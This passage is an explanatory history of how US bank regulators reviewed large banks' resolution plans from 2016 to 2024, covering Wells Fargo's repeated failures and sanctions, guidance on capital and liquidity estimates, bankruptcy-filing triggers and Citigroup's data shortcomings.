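| Lack of progress | 5 | Shared services at Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Wells Fargo; use of legal entity criteria at Bank of New York Mellon; preparation for regional sales at Wells Fargo |
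| Unsupported assumption | 3 | Bridge bank strategy at Bank of New York Mellon; trading strategy at JPMorgan; capital needs at State Street |
| Error | 1 | Financial information at Wells Fargo |
| **Total** | **20** | |

Vague text is the largest category, but it accounts for less than a third of the bullets. Five of the 16 headings are mainly about vague text, which is almost the same share.

Some of these classifications are debatable. State Street's criteria, which the agencies called "underdeveloped", are counted as vague because the agencies told the bank to make them "clear and actionable". JPMorgan's sale options are also counted as vague, though the bank had too few of them and described them in too little detail. The agencies complained of thin analysis or missing detail in at least four bullets that are in other categories in the table: Bank of New York Mellon's bridge bank strategy,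 State Street's liquidity, and JPMorgan's trading strategy and cash needs during bankruptcy. If those count as vagueness too, the total rises to ten, or half of the findings. Vagueness therefore seems to have been the main problem in about a third of the findings and part of the problem in about half.

The agencies did not reject any plan for vague text alone. Each of the five had at least one deficiency of another kind, and Bank of New York Mellon's had none in the vague category. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the agencies would have rejected a plan that was vague but otherwise sound. Such a plan may be uncommon, since a bank that has built the models and chosen its triggers can easily write them down.

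The agencies also graded similar faults differently at different banks. They said Bank of America's legal entity criteria "lack specificity", according to American Banker's guide to the letters. Bank of America's deficiencies covered only liquidity and governance, so this fault counted as a shortcoming, but a very similar one counted as a deficiency at Wells Fargo. Citigroup's triggers were weak and its liquidity plan lacked specificity about minimum cash needs, but neither agency found a deficiency in its living will.

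One explanation is that the agencies considered how much else depended on the missing detail. They noted that JPMorgan's strategy relied on filing for bankruptcy in time, and that Wells Fargo was still expanding and relied on regional sales. This fits the argument for expert judgment that officials had made to GAO. But the grades also depend on whether the two agencies agree, so they don't measure only how serious each fault was.

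### What publication changed

Until that day, the agencies had treated all feedback letters as confidential. Grosshandler, Krimminger and O'Neal (2016), all partners at the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, wrote in *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* that the agencies were also publicly discussing their determinations and review processes for the first time. They noted that this was consistent with GAO's call for more transparency.

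The agencies published the letters, so banks could now compare them. State Street could see that Wells Fargo had received the same warning about shared services, and every bank could see what the agencies had told JPMorgan to put into its triggers. The agencies also published definitions of "deficiency" and "shortcoming", which their 2011 rule had not included.

Publication put some pressure on the banks as well. Bank of America (2016) disclosed the rejection to investors in a securities filing. The agencies told each of the five banks to include a public section in its October submission explaining what it had done about its deficiencies. Outsiders could then compare that explanation with the published letter, although they still could not read the full plan.

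The agencies redacted parts of the published letters. In Wells Fargo's, they blacked out the statements they considered too vague, along with the number of regional units. In JPMorgan's, they removed most of the dollar amounts and the names of foreign branches. Another bank could learn that regulators would reject vague criteria, but it could not see wording that had failed or wording that had passed. According to American Banker, regulators credited Citigroup with developing specific criteria for simplifying its structure, but Citigroup's full plan was confidential.

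In the framework, the agencies named the areas they reviewed and described what they looked for, but they gave no scores, weights or passing marks. They said only that the nature of a bank's deficiencies, "rather than the number", determined how much it had to fix. A bank could use the framework to find weak points in its plan, but not to work out whether the plan would pass. The same day, the agencies issued new guidance for the 2017 plans, which was considerably more detailed.

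### How the banks reacted

In the statements that American Banker collected, none of the five banks openly disputed the findings. Wells Fargo said it was disappointed but called the feedback "constructive and valuable". Bank of America acknowledged it had "more work to do". Bank of New York Mellon and State Street (2016) promised to deal with the problems on time, and State Street added that it remained confident in its financial strength. The banks had little reason to argue with their regulators, since they needed their approval by October.

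On JPMorgan's earnings call that morning, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would do "everything possible" to fix the issue. "We have tons of liquidity," he said, adding that it would be surprising if JPMorgan could not satisfy the regulators when other firms could. This partly missed the agencies' point, which was that JPMorgan could not reliably estimate how much cash each subsidiary would need or show that the money would be available there, not that it had too little cash overall. Marianne Lake, the chief financial officer, was more cautious and expected "significant work".

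The banks that avoided a joint rejection responded more positively. Citigroup's chief executive, Michael Corbat, was pleased that neither agency had found any deficiencies, and Goldman Sachs said it had made "significant progress", according to Lincoln Daily News.

The Financial Services Forum (2016), an industry group, described the remaining problems as "technical shortcomings". It emphasized that the process was meant to be repeated and that large banks had doubled their capital and tripled their liquidity over the previous six years. That phrase fits some findings reasonably well, such as the missing days in JPMorgan's cash forecasts. It fits less well for a bank that had not identified the services it would need to keep running, or for one whose directors had no defined point at which to file for bankruptcy.

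Hoenig (2016), in *FDIC Board Meeting Statement of Vice Chairman Thomas M. Hoenig*, agreed with the staff's general conclusions but was much more pessimistic about all eight banks, including Citigroup. He said that none had yet shown it could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way, and that their debts remained a problem no plan could solve. The eight were leveraged at nearly 18 to 1 on average, compared with 10 to 1 for the rest of the industry. If one of them failed, Hoenig argued, markets would immediately begin to doubt the others. Each bank had assumed in its living will that the other large banks would survive the shock, which he considered unrealistic.

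## April 2016 to April 2017: detailed guidance, rewritten plans and sanctions on Wells Fargo

In their April 2016 letters, the agencies told five banks how to fix particular faults by October. The same day, they issued guidance to all eight large US banks for the full plans due in July 2017. It was formally non-binding, but the agencies warned that they might jointly reject a 2017 plan that did not deal satisfactorily with the subjects in the guidance.

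The Federal Reserve and FDIC now wanted much more from the banks, for example on shared services. For the 2015 plans, they had asked each bank to analyze how it would keep these services running and to provide "an actionable implementation plan" for doing so. *Guidance for 2017 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions By Domestic Covered Companies* asked for a list of all the critical services, a map of which parts of the bank relied on each one, and written agreements between the subsidiaries that provided and received them. Subsidiaries that provided services also needed enough working capital to keep going, normally for six months.

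### Four estimates of what a failure would take

Much of the guidance concerns four estimates each bank had to be able to make, two for capital and two for liquidity. In each pair, one estimate covers what the bank holds today and where in the group it holds it, and the other covers how much its subsidiaries would need after the parent company filed for bankruptcy.

- **Resolution capital adequacy and positioning (RCAP).** The group needs enough capital and long-term debt to absorb its losses and rebuild its material entities. It also has to decide where to keep these resources. Resources already inside a subsidiary are certain to be there in a crisis, but the parent can send its own to whichever subsidiary turns out to need them. The agencies told banks not to rely entirely on either approach.
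- **Resolution capital execution need (RCEN).** This is the capital each material entity would need after the parent's filing to keep operating or wind down in an orderly way. Regulated subsidiaries had to have at least enough to count as "well-capitalized". Those without capital requirements needed roughly what it takes to earn an investment-grade credit rating.
- **Resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning (RLAP).** This is the 30-day calculation for each material entity that the agencies had required of JPMorgan, and they now applied it to all eight banks. The parent must hold enough liquid assets to cover all the subsidiaries' shortfalls added together, without counting any surpluses.
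- **Resolution liquidity execution need (RLEN).** This is the liquidity the surviving subsidiaries would need after the parent's filing. It includes the minimum each one needs to operate from day to day, and its peak need for funding before it stabilizes. The bank has to support the estimate with daily cash flow forecasts.

The agencies specified how to make these estimates but generally left the amounts to the banks. This seems sensible, since a bank knows its own cash flows much better than its regulators do. It also gives the regulators specific estimates to challenge. Asking why a bank expects to lose only a tenth of some type of funding in a month is more productive than arguing about whether its liquidity planning is "robust".

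### Turning "in time" into a number

The agencies said a bank should file for bankruptcy "in a timely way", which they explained as "prior to the firm's HQLA falling below the RLEN estimate". HQLA, or high-quality liquid assets, are cash and securities that the bank can sell quickly without losing much on the price.

An invented example shows what follows from this definition. Suppose a bank has $280 billion of liquid assets when a run begins, and loses $25 billion a day. Its RLEN estimate is $180 billion, so it needs that much left on the day it files. Its lawyers and directors need two days to prepare the filing, during which the bank will lose another $50 billion. They must therefore start preparing when liquid assets reach $230 billion:

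$$\$180\text{bn} + (2 \times \$25\text{bn}) = \$230\text{bn}$$

| End of day | Liquid assets | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $280bn | The run begins |
| 1 | $255bn | Staff report the losses to senior managers |
| 2 | $230bn | The bank reaches its trigger, and the directors start preparing to file |
| 3 | $205bn | Preparation continues |
| 4 | $180bn | The parent files with just enough left to carry out the plan |

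The plan might instead say only that the directors will file "in a timely manner". At the end of day two the bank still has $50 billion more than it needs, so a hopeful director could reasonably want to wait and see if the run stops. But if the directors start preparing a day later, the bank will have $155 billion when it files, which is $25 billion too little. If they wait until liquid assets have fallen to $180 billion, it will be $50 billion short. Either way, they could say they had acted in a timely manner.

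A regulator reading the vague version beforehand also has little to check. If the plan gives the number, the regulator can ask whether the subsidiaries need $180 billion, whether an outflow of $25 billion a day is realistic and whether the lawyers could be ready in two days. The number could still be wrong. If the outflow doubled to $50 billion a day once the bank reached its trigger, the bank would have only $130 billion left when it filed. A real bank would need a cushion and would have to keep updating its estimates during the run.

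The agencies told all eight banks, as they had told JPMorgan, to link triggers to specific actions. Each bank needed more than one trigger, and the triggers had to mark when it moved from normal business into stress and then into the "runway", the last period before bankruptcy. Each trigger had to come early enough for the bank to finish the actions that followed, including drafting the bankruptcy petition and the requests its lawyers would make to the court on the first day.

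These triggers belonged in the board playbooks, which also had to name who was responsible for each action and give a timeframe. Each playbook had to cover the directors' legal duties and possible conflicts of interest, for instance where the same people sat on the boards of the parent and a subsidiary. These duties matter because the parent's creditors may challenge large payments it makes to its subsidiaries just before going bankrupt. The agencies therefore asked for a detailed legal analysis of such challenges, and told banks to consider signing a contract in advance that would oblige the parent to provide the money.

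Wells Fargo's *Resolution Plan* (2017), filed the following July, gives some idea of what a bank did with these instructions. The bank defined five levels of severity, from normal operation to resolution, and planned to update its RLEN estimate monthly in normal times and daily under stress. Reaching a trigger would not automatically move it from one level to the next, since managers would also consider things like how fast its condition was worsening. But the bank had signed contracts under which reaching certain triggers would automatically release money to its main operating subsidiaries, without a vote by any board. So it kept some discretion over when to declare a crisis, but much less over whether to support its subsidiaries. The plan's public section doesn't give the trigger levels, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation above for Wells Fargo.

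### Services, subsidiaries and the limits of the guidance

If a bank's service map showed that a critical service depended on an awkward chain of subsidiaries, the agencies wanted the bank to take this into account in its legal entity rationalization criteria. Agreements for critical services also had to prevent the provider from automatically cutting off service when another part of the group went bankrupt. Banks had to check their contracts with outside suppliers for the same problem.

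The criteria had to make it easy to send capital and liquidity to material entities, make it easy to sell or close parts of the group, protect the insured bank from the group's other businesses, and keep complexity to a minimum. The guidance here was looser. The agencies asked for "clean lines of ownership" and for few redundant or dormant subsidiaries, but did not set a maximum. They were more exact about businesses that a bank might sell in a crisis. Each needed its own financial statements, a valuation and an assessment of legal risks, and the bank had to keep these in a data room for buyers and update them every year.

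In its memo on the April decisions, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb called the agencies' combined demands the "most prescriptive and intrusive supervisory approach yet seen". It accepted that they might make some banks easier to resolve, but worried that pushing every bank toward one pattern of debt, equity and legal structure could make banks less flexible, and perhaps even less resilient in an unforeseen kind of crisis. Detailed guidance does carry this risk, because if regulators are wrong about how to prepare, every firm that follows their instructions will be badly prepared in the same way.

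### The October 2016 submissions

All eight banks made submissions to the agencies by October 1, 2016. The five with rejected plans had to show that they had fixed their deficiencies (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2016), while Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup had to report their progress on lesser weaknesses.

Bank of America's *2016 Resolution Plan Submission* (2016) has separate parts on its triggers and its board playbooks, both of which the agencies had found underdeveloped in April. It also covers the bank's three shortcomings, one of which concerned its legal entity criteria.

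Bank of New York Mellon switched to a "single point of entry" strategy, in which only the parent company goes into bankruptcy. The agencies had offered the option of a new strategy in April. In 2015, Bank of New York Mellon and Wells Fargo had been the only two of the eight banks to rely on a bridge bank, according to a table by the accounting firm PwC (2015). The other six already planned a single point of entry. Wells Fargo kept its bridge bank strategy, so it had to show that the FDIC could split the bridge bank into regions and sell them.

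The public section of Wells Fargo's *2016 Resolution Plan Submission* (2016) quotes each of the agencies' findings and then describes what the bank had done about it, which makes the rejected plan unusually easy to compare with its replacement.

To prevent a repeat of the errors in its 2015 plan, Wells Fargo put its chief financial officer in charge of the committee overseeing the plan. It had more than doubled its planning office's staff since filing the 2015 plan, and expected to double it again within six to 12 months. One team would test the data and the controls on financial projections, another would challenge the assumptions, and the internal auditors would check the whole process every year.

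For shared services, the agencies had ruled out a general statement that everything was "in the bank chain". Wells Fargo instead produced a catalog of services in 19 categories. The bank called a service critical if losing it suddenly would seriously disrupt a critical operation, or if an orderly resolution required it. For each critical service, the catalog listed the subsidiary that provided it, the parts of the bank that received it, and the staff, buildings, software and suppliers it depended on.

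The bank also worked out what would happen to its staff if it sold a region. Some would probably move to the buyer, and others would stay to run critical services or help complete the sale. A buyer would get loans, deposits and branches, but generally not the operations centers or technology in the area. Wells Fargo said it could therefore confirm that no critical service would leave with a region. Regulators can check this claim against the catalog, which they could not do with a general assurance about the bank chain.

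Wells Fargo replaced its vague legal entity criteria with new ones, each with a reason and guidance that included examples. It drew up a decision tree for events that might change its structure, such as a merger, a new product or expansion into a new region. It also piloted the criteria and said the results helped show they were "clear and actionable", the wording of the agencies' requirement. It had not yet applied them to the whole group, but planned to do so before filing its next full plan in July 2017.

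### Wells Fargo fails again

On December 13, 2016, the boards of the Federal Reserve and FDIC unanimously decided that Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and State Street had fixed their deficiencies. Wells Fargo had fixed only its governance deficiency, according to *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2016). Its shared services and legal entity criteria were still deficient.

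The agencies objected mainly to Wells Fargo's promises of future work. They criticized the bank for not providing enough detail, and in one case for offering only "additional research" and "further assessment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds slap restrictions on Wells Fargo after finding bank unprepared* (2016). American Banker's *Why Wells Failed Its Second Living Will Test* quotes their letter, in which they told the bank that having "a plan to eventually take the initial steps" toward identifying what it needed to do was "not sufficient". They also said that its plans to simplify its structure did not address the particular risks of its bridge bank strategy.

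Wells Fargo's criteria were vague in 2015, and in 2016 its account of what it would do with them was vague. The agencies did accept some promises of future work. In April they had allowed Bank of America and JPMorgan to submit project plans for their triggers, but a project plan sets out tasks and dates. Wells Fargo seems to have been promising to find out what the tasks were, even though the agencies had told it to have its criteria in place by October.

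Wells Fargo's second failure surprised many people, because it was widely considered one of the simplest of the large banks. American Banker's anonymous sources suggested that the bank had put too few resources into the work and might have been distracted by the scandal over about two million accounts that employees had opened without customers' permission. Wells Fargo settled with regulators over the accounts in September 2016, just before the deadline, and its chief executive left in October.

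The scandal might also have made the regulators harsher. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment firm Cowen & Co., told clients that the pressure was "to be tough on Wells Fargo", the Los Angeles Times reported. That pressure may have affected how the agencies treated borderline points, but it cannot fully explain their decision, because they had identified the same weaknesses in April, months before the settlement.

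Others blamed the bridge bank. Karen Petrou of the consulting firm Federal Financial Analytics said in the firm's *Four Takeaways After Wells Failed Its Living Will Test* that the agencies "really do favor single point of entry". Wells Fargo had failed with a bridge bank in its plan, while Bank of New York Mellon had passed after dropping its own. Senior agency officials told reporters that they had no preference. Later events partly support the officials, since Wells Fargo passed in April 2017 and still had a bridge bank in its July plan. The strategy probably made Wells Fargo's task harder, because it had to explain how to take its bank apart, while the others planned to leave theirs whole.

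### The sanctions

The agencies immediately barred Wells Fargo from establishing international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. The bank had to submit a revised plan by March 31, 2017.

The agencies also announced that if the revision failed, they would limit the bank's non-bank and broker-dealer assets to their levels on September 30, 2016. If the bank had still not fixed the deficiencies within two years, they could force it to sell assets. Wells Fargo therefore knew the next penalty and the date from which it could apply. In effect, the agencies had set a trigger for their own action, although they would still have to agree that the deficiencies remained.

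The choice of sanctions makes sense, because each new foreign bank or non-bank subsidiary could have made Wells Fargo harder to take apart. But the sanctions did little harm to its main business, because it could still lend and take deposits in the United States as before. According to its October submission, its main bank and that bank's subsidiaries held about 90 percent of the group's assets, and foreign loans were about 6 percent of its lending. Even the threatened cap would have covered only the part of the group outside the main bank. Wells Fargo's shares fell by less than 1 percent in after-hours trading.

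Being the only large bank to fail the review probably embarrassed Wells Fargo further, especially during the accounts scandal. The bank said it was disappointed and expected to resolve the agencies' concerns by March.

### What the agencies accepted in April 2017

The bank did so, and on April 24, 2017, just over four months after imposing the restrictions, the agencies unanimously lifted them, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017). The main passages of their letter appear in HousingWire's *Wells Fargo clears living will hurdle; sanctions removed by Fed, FDIC*.

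The agencies concluded that Wells Fargo had shown its legal entity criteria to be clear and actionable given its bridge bank strategy. They relied on examples where applying the criteria had already led the bank to change its structure. The bank had also analyzed how the criteria dealt with the risks of a bridge bank, and had formal procedures to make sure it kept applying them.

On shared services, Wells Fargo had built its service map into the criteria and used them to find arrangements that did not fit. In October it had still been planning to look for these. The agencies accepted that it was "taking appropriate action" on them, so it did not have to finish the work.

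The request for examples is the most useful part of this for judging other vague documents. It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether a criterion is specific enough. If a firm can point to a subsidiary it moved or closed because of the criterion, the criterion affected at least one decision. A firm could choose flattering examples or describe a change it had already planned, so the examples are better evidence when regulators can also see the firm's whole structure.

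Wells Fargo's public section from July 2017 summarizes its criteria, though it may not reproduce the wording that the agencies approved. Some criteria leave little room for argument. The bank must keep its retail and institutional securities dealers in separate companies, and must either put staff in the subsidiary they support or sign an agreement covering their services. Others are still quite vague, and two managers could disagree about how to apply them. The bank may set up a new international subsidiary only if it "does not impede the overall resolution of the Company", and must "limit the number" of subsidiaries that provide the same critical service, with no maximum given. The examples beside the criteria help somewhat. Under the heading of protecting the insured bank, Wells Fargo reported moving employees who supported critical services from other subsidiaries into the main bank.

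The July plan also suggests why the agencies were right to insist on a map. In 2015 Wells Fargo named four material entities besides the parent. In 2017 it named ten, four of them because other parts of the group needed their services. Two of those four belonged to the parent company rather than to the main bank. A statement that all critical services were in the bank chain would have missed those two, at least as the group stood in 2017.

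It is not entirely clear what persuaded the agencies. Gallagher Fauver's *The Long Journey to "Adequate"* (2017), a student article in a banking law review, points out that Wells Fargo's report for the first quarter of 2017 described a new agreement for supporting its subsidiaries, which resembled part of a single-point-of-entry strategy. The Federal Reserve would not clarify the bank's existing strategy. The published passages of the letter don't mention the agreement as a reason for the decision, but outsiders could not read the revised plan.

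### Threat or precision?

The April 2016 letters combined precise instructions with a deadline and a legal threat, and four of the five banks did what the letters required in less than six months. Banks had responded much more slowly to the agencies' earlier guidance and 2014 joint letters. But because the agencies introduced all of these together, the result does not show whether the precise instructions mattered more than the deadline and threat.

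Bank of America's case provides some evidence that the threat of sanctions had an effect. The agencies identified its deficiencies and shortcomings in the same letter, but only the deficiencies could lead to sanctions if the bank missed the October deadline. Bank of America's *2017 Public Executive Summary* (2017) describes the October submission as covering the "remediation" of the two deficiencies and "progress" on the three shortcomings. The bank apparently did the work with legal consequences first, but it may simply have been following the agencies' timetable. The deadline and the threat are hard to separate because the agencies attached both to the same findings.

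The threat of penalties was not enough to make Wells Fargo fix all three of its deficiencies. Each had the same deadline and could have led to the same sanctions, but the bank fixed only the one in governance. For that deficiency, the agencies had asked for a process of checking and oversight, which a bank can set up fairly quickly by hiring people and reorganizing committees. The legal entity criteria had to be "clear, actionable", a looser demand that was harder to meet because the bank had to rethink how it was organized.

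More precise instructions might have helped with the criteria, but they would not have been enough for shared services. The agencies had already given Wells Fargo fairly precise instructions to identify the services, map them and build the map into its criteria. The bank had produced a catalog by October and still failed, probably because it couldn't build a map into criteria that were inadequate. So its case partly reflects how long difficult work takes, regardless of the letter's wording or the penalty.

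It is also unclear how much the sanctions accomplished. Wells Fargo met the March deadline after they took effect, but by then it also had a second letter explaining what was missing, a larger planning staff and nearly six more months. It had already intended to apply its criteria to the whole group before July, so the sanctions may only have made it do so a few months sooner. On the other hand, Donald Trump had just won the presidency after promising to dismantle much of the Dodd-Frank Act. Wells Fargo complied anyway, though it might have waited if it had thought the threat was empty.

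The agencies' approval meant only that they were satisfied with the banks' answers on the specific deficiencies, not that anyone had tried to sell one of Wells Fargo's regions or produce JPMorgan's cash estimates during a run. The decisions in December and April applied only to the 2015 plans. Wells Fargo's next full plan was due on July 1, less than ten weeks after the agencies lifted the restrictions on the bank, and they could still reject it.

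## 2017 to 2024: from checking what plans say to testing what banks can do

The agencies did not reject any of the eight plans that the largest US banks filed in July 2017, including Wells Fargo's. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) credited the banks with significant progress, such as changing their corporate structures so that investors could absorb losses in an orderly way. It also identified shortcomings at Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. GAO later classified three of the four as problems with legal entity rationalization, on which Wells Fargo had failed twice in 2016, and the fourth as a derivatives problem.

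All eight banks also had more work to do on liquidity within the group, loss-absorbing capacity inside subsidiaries, derivatives, and payment, clearing and settlement. These were not formal findings, but the agencies asked much harder questions about derivatives in 2024.

A year later, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2018) similarly found shortcomings but no deficiencies in the plans of four foreign banks: Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS. The agencies confirmed in *Agencies announce several resolution plan actions* (2020) that all four had fixed the shortcomings.

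### The 2019 rule

The largest banks were supposed to file every year, but in practice they had been filing every two. The agencies made the two-year cycle official in a new rule that took effect at the end of 2019. The eight banks now alternate between full plans and "targeted" ones, so a full plan is due only every four years. Targeted plans cover capital, liquidity, material changes since the last plan and any specific questions the agencies ask. Other large banks file every three years, with a full plan every six.

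Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the rule and objected most to the six-year gap, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Revising Resolution Plan Requirements* (2019). The Federal Reserve and FDIC received 14 comment letters on the proposal. Some commenters worried that a bank could become much harder to resolve between plans. Others replied that banks needed time to act on feedback, and the unworkable annual schedule of 2012 to 2014 supports their argument. The rule partly addresses the worry about gaps. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a bank must notify the agencies within 45 days of a major merger or similar event, and the agencies can jointly demand an update at any time.

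The agencies also agreed to generally send feedback and guidance at least 12 months before a bank's next plan was due, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Finalize New Structure for Resolution Planning* (2019). They missed this deadline in the first round for the eight US banks. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2022) extended the deadline for feedback on the 2021 plans on the day it was due, and the banks got their letters in late November, about seven months before they had to file again. The agencies sent their letters on the 2023 plans ten days before the deadline.

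In the new rule, the agencies dropped the separate check for completeness and left missing contents to the main review. A bank must still provide the information and access to staff that the agencies jointly consider necessary to judge whether its plan is credible and whether it can carry the plan out. A bank can write a good plan without being able to carry it out, and from 2019 the agencies focused increasingly on whether banks could carry out their plans.

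### Producing reliable numbers under stress

All of the eight banks except Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had the same kind of shortcoming in their 2019 plans. The Federal Reserve and FDIC doubted that these six banks could reliably produce the data they would need in a crisis, such as the capital and liquidity at each important subsidiary (*Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks*, 2019).

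By then the banks had written triggers based on this kind of data. A bank can spend months preparing an estimate for its plan, but in a run it would need a new one every day. If it cannot produce the number in time, its directors will not know that the bank has reached the trigger, however precisely the plan defines it. This is presumably why GAO classified all six shortcomings under governance.

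The banks had until March 2020 to explain how they would fix the problem. In their letters, the agencies said they expected their review of the next plans to focus on testing the banks' capabilities.

In November 2022, the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that all six banks had fixed their earlier shortcomings. But in the same announcement, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022), they identified a new shortcoming in Citigroup's 2021 plan, concerning the quality and management of its data. The Federal Reserve had already raised these problems in an October 2020 enforcement action. Citigroup had fixed one shortcoming about data and received another, so a closed finding doesn't necessarily mean that a bank has solved the underlying problem.

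The newsletter bankregblog, in *Citigroup's Resolution Planning Shortcomings*, quoted the agencies' instructions. Citigroup was already preparing an improvement plan under the enforcement order. By January 31, 2023, it had to identify which actions in that plan would help it produce the data it needed for a resolution, explain how each would help, and say which mattered most. It also had to explain how it would show that its data had become more accurate and timely. The agencies said they would jointly declare a deficiency if they found these documents materially incomplete, or if Citigroup did not finish the priority actions by the dates in its improvement plan.

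They had not done so by June 2024, when the shortcoming was still open. GAO reported that one bank, unnamed but presumably Citigroup, still had an open shortcoming in April 2025 and was working to an extended timetable. Citigroup may never have met the conditions for a deficiency, but a threat puts less pressure on a bank when the deadline can be extended.

Michael Hsu, the acting comptroller of the currency and a member of the FDIC's board, said of the 2022 decision that "resolvability is about capabilities, not just passing a paper test", according to Banking Exchange's *Regulators tell Citigroup to address data management issues*. Rohit Chopra, another board member and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wanted to call Citigroup's weakness a deficiency. He argued that a bank with known problems estimating its capital and liquidity needs in ordinary times could not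 be expected to estimate them accurately as it headed into bankruptcy.

The wording of the letter gave Chopra some support. As bankregblog pointed out, the agencies wrote that Citigroup's data problems "could undermine the feasibility of" its plan, which is how their own rule defines a deficiency. Yet they called the problems a shortcoming, the less serious finding. They had added definitions of both terms to the rule three years earlier, in 2019, to make their standards clearer.

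### Credit Suisse's missing detail

In December 2022, the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced results for 71 other domestic and foreign banks in a separate release, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review for certain domestic and foreign banks* (2022). They found two deficiencies in Credit Suisse's 2021 plan for its US operations, one in governance and one in the bank's ability to forecast cash flows. These were the first deficiencies the two agencies had jointly found in any bank's plan since April 2016.

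They also had more to do with missing detail than most of the 2016 findings did. *Credit Suisse, BNP faulted by U.S. bank regulators for resolution plans* (Lang 2022, Reuters) reports that the agencies could not assess whether the plan was feasible because it lacked detail and necessary information. American Banker's *Regulators flag problems with Credit Suisse and BNP's living wills* quotes the letter at more length. The agencies told Credit Suisse that it had left out required material on capital, liquidity and how it would recapitalize its subsidiaries. Its "most significant omission" was an adequate description of the capital and liquidity capabilities its strategy depended on. It also had not clearly explained how it would identify the client information it needed to keep payment and clearing services running.

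An outsider could not have guessed this from the public section of the plan, where Credit Suisse called the agencies' 2020 decision a "significant milestone" that had strengthened its belief in an orderly resolution. The agencies evidently no longer took such statements on trust, and told the bank to set up processes to ensure that its future claims about fixing weaknesses were "accurate and valid".

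Credit Suisse had until May 31, 2023, to submit a revised plan showing that it had fixed its governance, and until July 2024 to fix its forecasts. The second deadline gave the bank about 19 months, compared with the default of 90 days. The bank collapsed in March 2023, before either deadline.

BNP Paribas received only a shortcoming, although its 2021 plan did not respond to earlier feedback. The agencies had asked it to explain how its US business in repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing secured by securities, would continue if its American securities dealer failed. In 2016 the agencies had said they could find a deficiency merely because a bank had not made progress on earlier feedback. This time they warned that the weakness would become a deficiency if BNP Paribas continued to ignore it, Banking Dive reported. Chopra wrote in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* that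 he would have supported a deficiency at once. He warned against "grade inflation", in which a plan that fails the legal test gets a lesser finding because other banks' plans are worse.

### June 2024: new assumptions, same calculation

For the 2023 plans, the agencies tested whether a bank could redo one of its most important calculations, on unwinding its derivatives, when they changed the assumptions. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. If the parent company filed for bankruptcy, its trading subsidiaries would have to unwind large portfolios of these contracts by closing them out or transferring them to other firms. This costs money and uses up cash, so the bank has to include it in its estimates of the capital (RCEN) and liquidity (RLEN) its subsidiaries would need after the filing.

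The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) described the test in their letter to Citigroup. They gave the bank a scenario with different inputs from those in its plan and asked it to simulate the unwinding twice, first in a "fast run" with a short deadline, then in a "slow run" with time to check the information through its usual governance procedures. The agencies wanted to know whether Citigroup could quickly produce an accurate analysis for a scenario it had not prepared for.

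Citigroup's estimates of both RCEN and RLEN were "materially inaccurate," partly because its forecasting systems could not incorporate updated stress scenarios and assumptions. Unreliable data also contributed, because the extra controls meant to compensate for it were inadequate.

The invented bank in the previous section shows why the error matters. Its RLEN estimate was $180 billion, it was losing $25 billion a day, and it needed two days to prepare its filing, so its directors had to start when liquid assets reached $230 billion. Suppose interest rates have moved since the bank wrote its plan, and unwinding its derivatives will now take $25 billion more. The directors should start preparing at $255 billion:

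$$\$205\text{bn} + (2 \times \$25\text{bn}) = \$255\text{bn}$$

The bank reaches that level a day earlier. If its systems can't account for the new interest rates, the directors will follow the plan exactly and still file a day late, with $25 billion less than the bank needs.

Three other banks had related problems, according to the letters quoted by American Banker:

- **Bank of America** could not use dates outside its normal production process for some derivatives and trading positions when estimating what the unwinding would require. A bank doesn't choose the date on which it fails, so this could matter a lot.
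- **Goldman Sachs** did not convince the agencies that it could divide its portfolio in enough detail. Some contracts are much more complicated than others, and without grouping them properly the bank could not accurately measure how long it would take to get out of them or how much it would cost.
- **JPMorgan** could not update certain economic conditions when calculating the capital and liquidity it would need for the unwinding.

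The agencies classed all these weaknesses as shortcomings. They found no shortcomings in the plans of Bank of New York Mellon, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). In letters sent in 2026, they closed the derivatives findings.

Regulators would have struggled to find some of these faults by reading the plans. A plan can contain a complete set of estimates and explain the method and assumptions in detail, even if the bank's systems cannot repeat the calculation with different inputs. The agencies had asked for specific numbers since 2016, and they could now check whether a bank could produce new ones.

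Testing also let banks show that some of their capabilities worked. In another exercise where the agencies changed the conditions, Citigroup successfully used its everyday systems for managing collateral, the assets that secure its obligations. It also showed that its daily cash forecasting could support the extra reporting it would need in a resolution.

Citigroup also had to demonstrate that its fix worked. By September 1, 2024, it had to send the agencies a list of the main actions it would take, with expected completion dates. In its 2025 plan, it had to report on its own tests of the improved systems and provide independent confirmation that the work was finished, the controls functioned and the results were reliable. The agencies also thought it should send regular progress reports to them and its board, highlighting any missed or extended deadlines.

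The regulators then asked all eight banks to plan for their estimates being wrong. Each bank had to discuss contingency planning in its 2025 plan. According to the more detailed explanation in its letter, Citigroup had to describe how it would keep critical operations going if it had significantly less capital and liquidity than it needed after filing for bankruptcy, for example by slowing some payments or negotiating with its trading partners. Each bank also had to address the foreign government approvals its strategy required. Citigroup had to identify each approval, how and when it would apply, and what might prevent it from getting the approval.

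### The split over Citigroup

The two agencies agreed on what was wrong at Citigroup but not on how serious it was. The FDIC called the weakness a deficiency because of its "magnitude and impact", and concluded that Citigroup's plan failed the test in section 165(d). The Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming, and under the rule for split votes it was treated as a shortcoming. Citigroup had until July 2025 to fix it, with no 90-day deadline and no immediate prospect of sanctions. American Banker called the FDIC's finding "largely symbolic".

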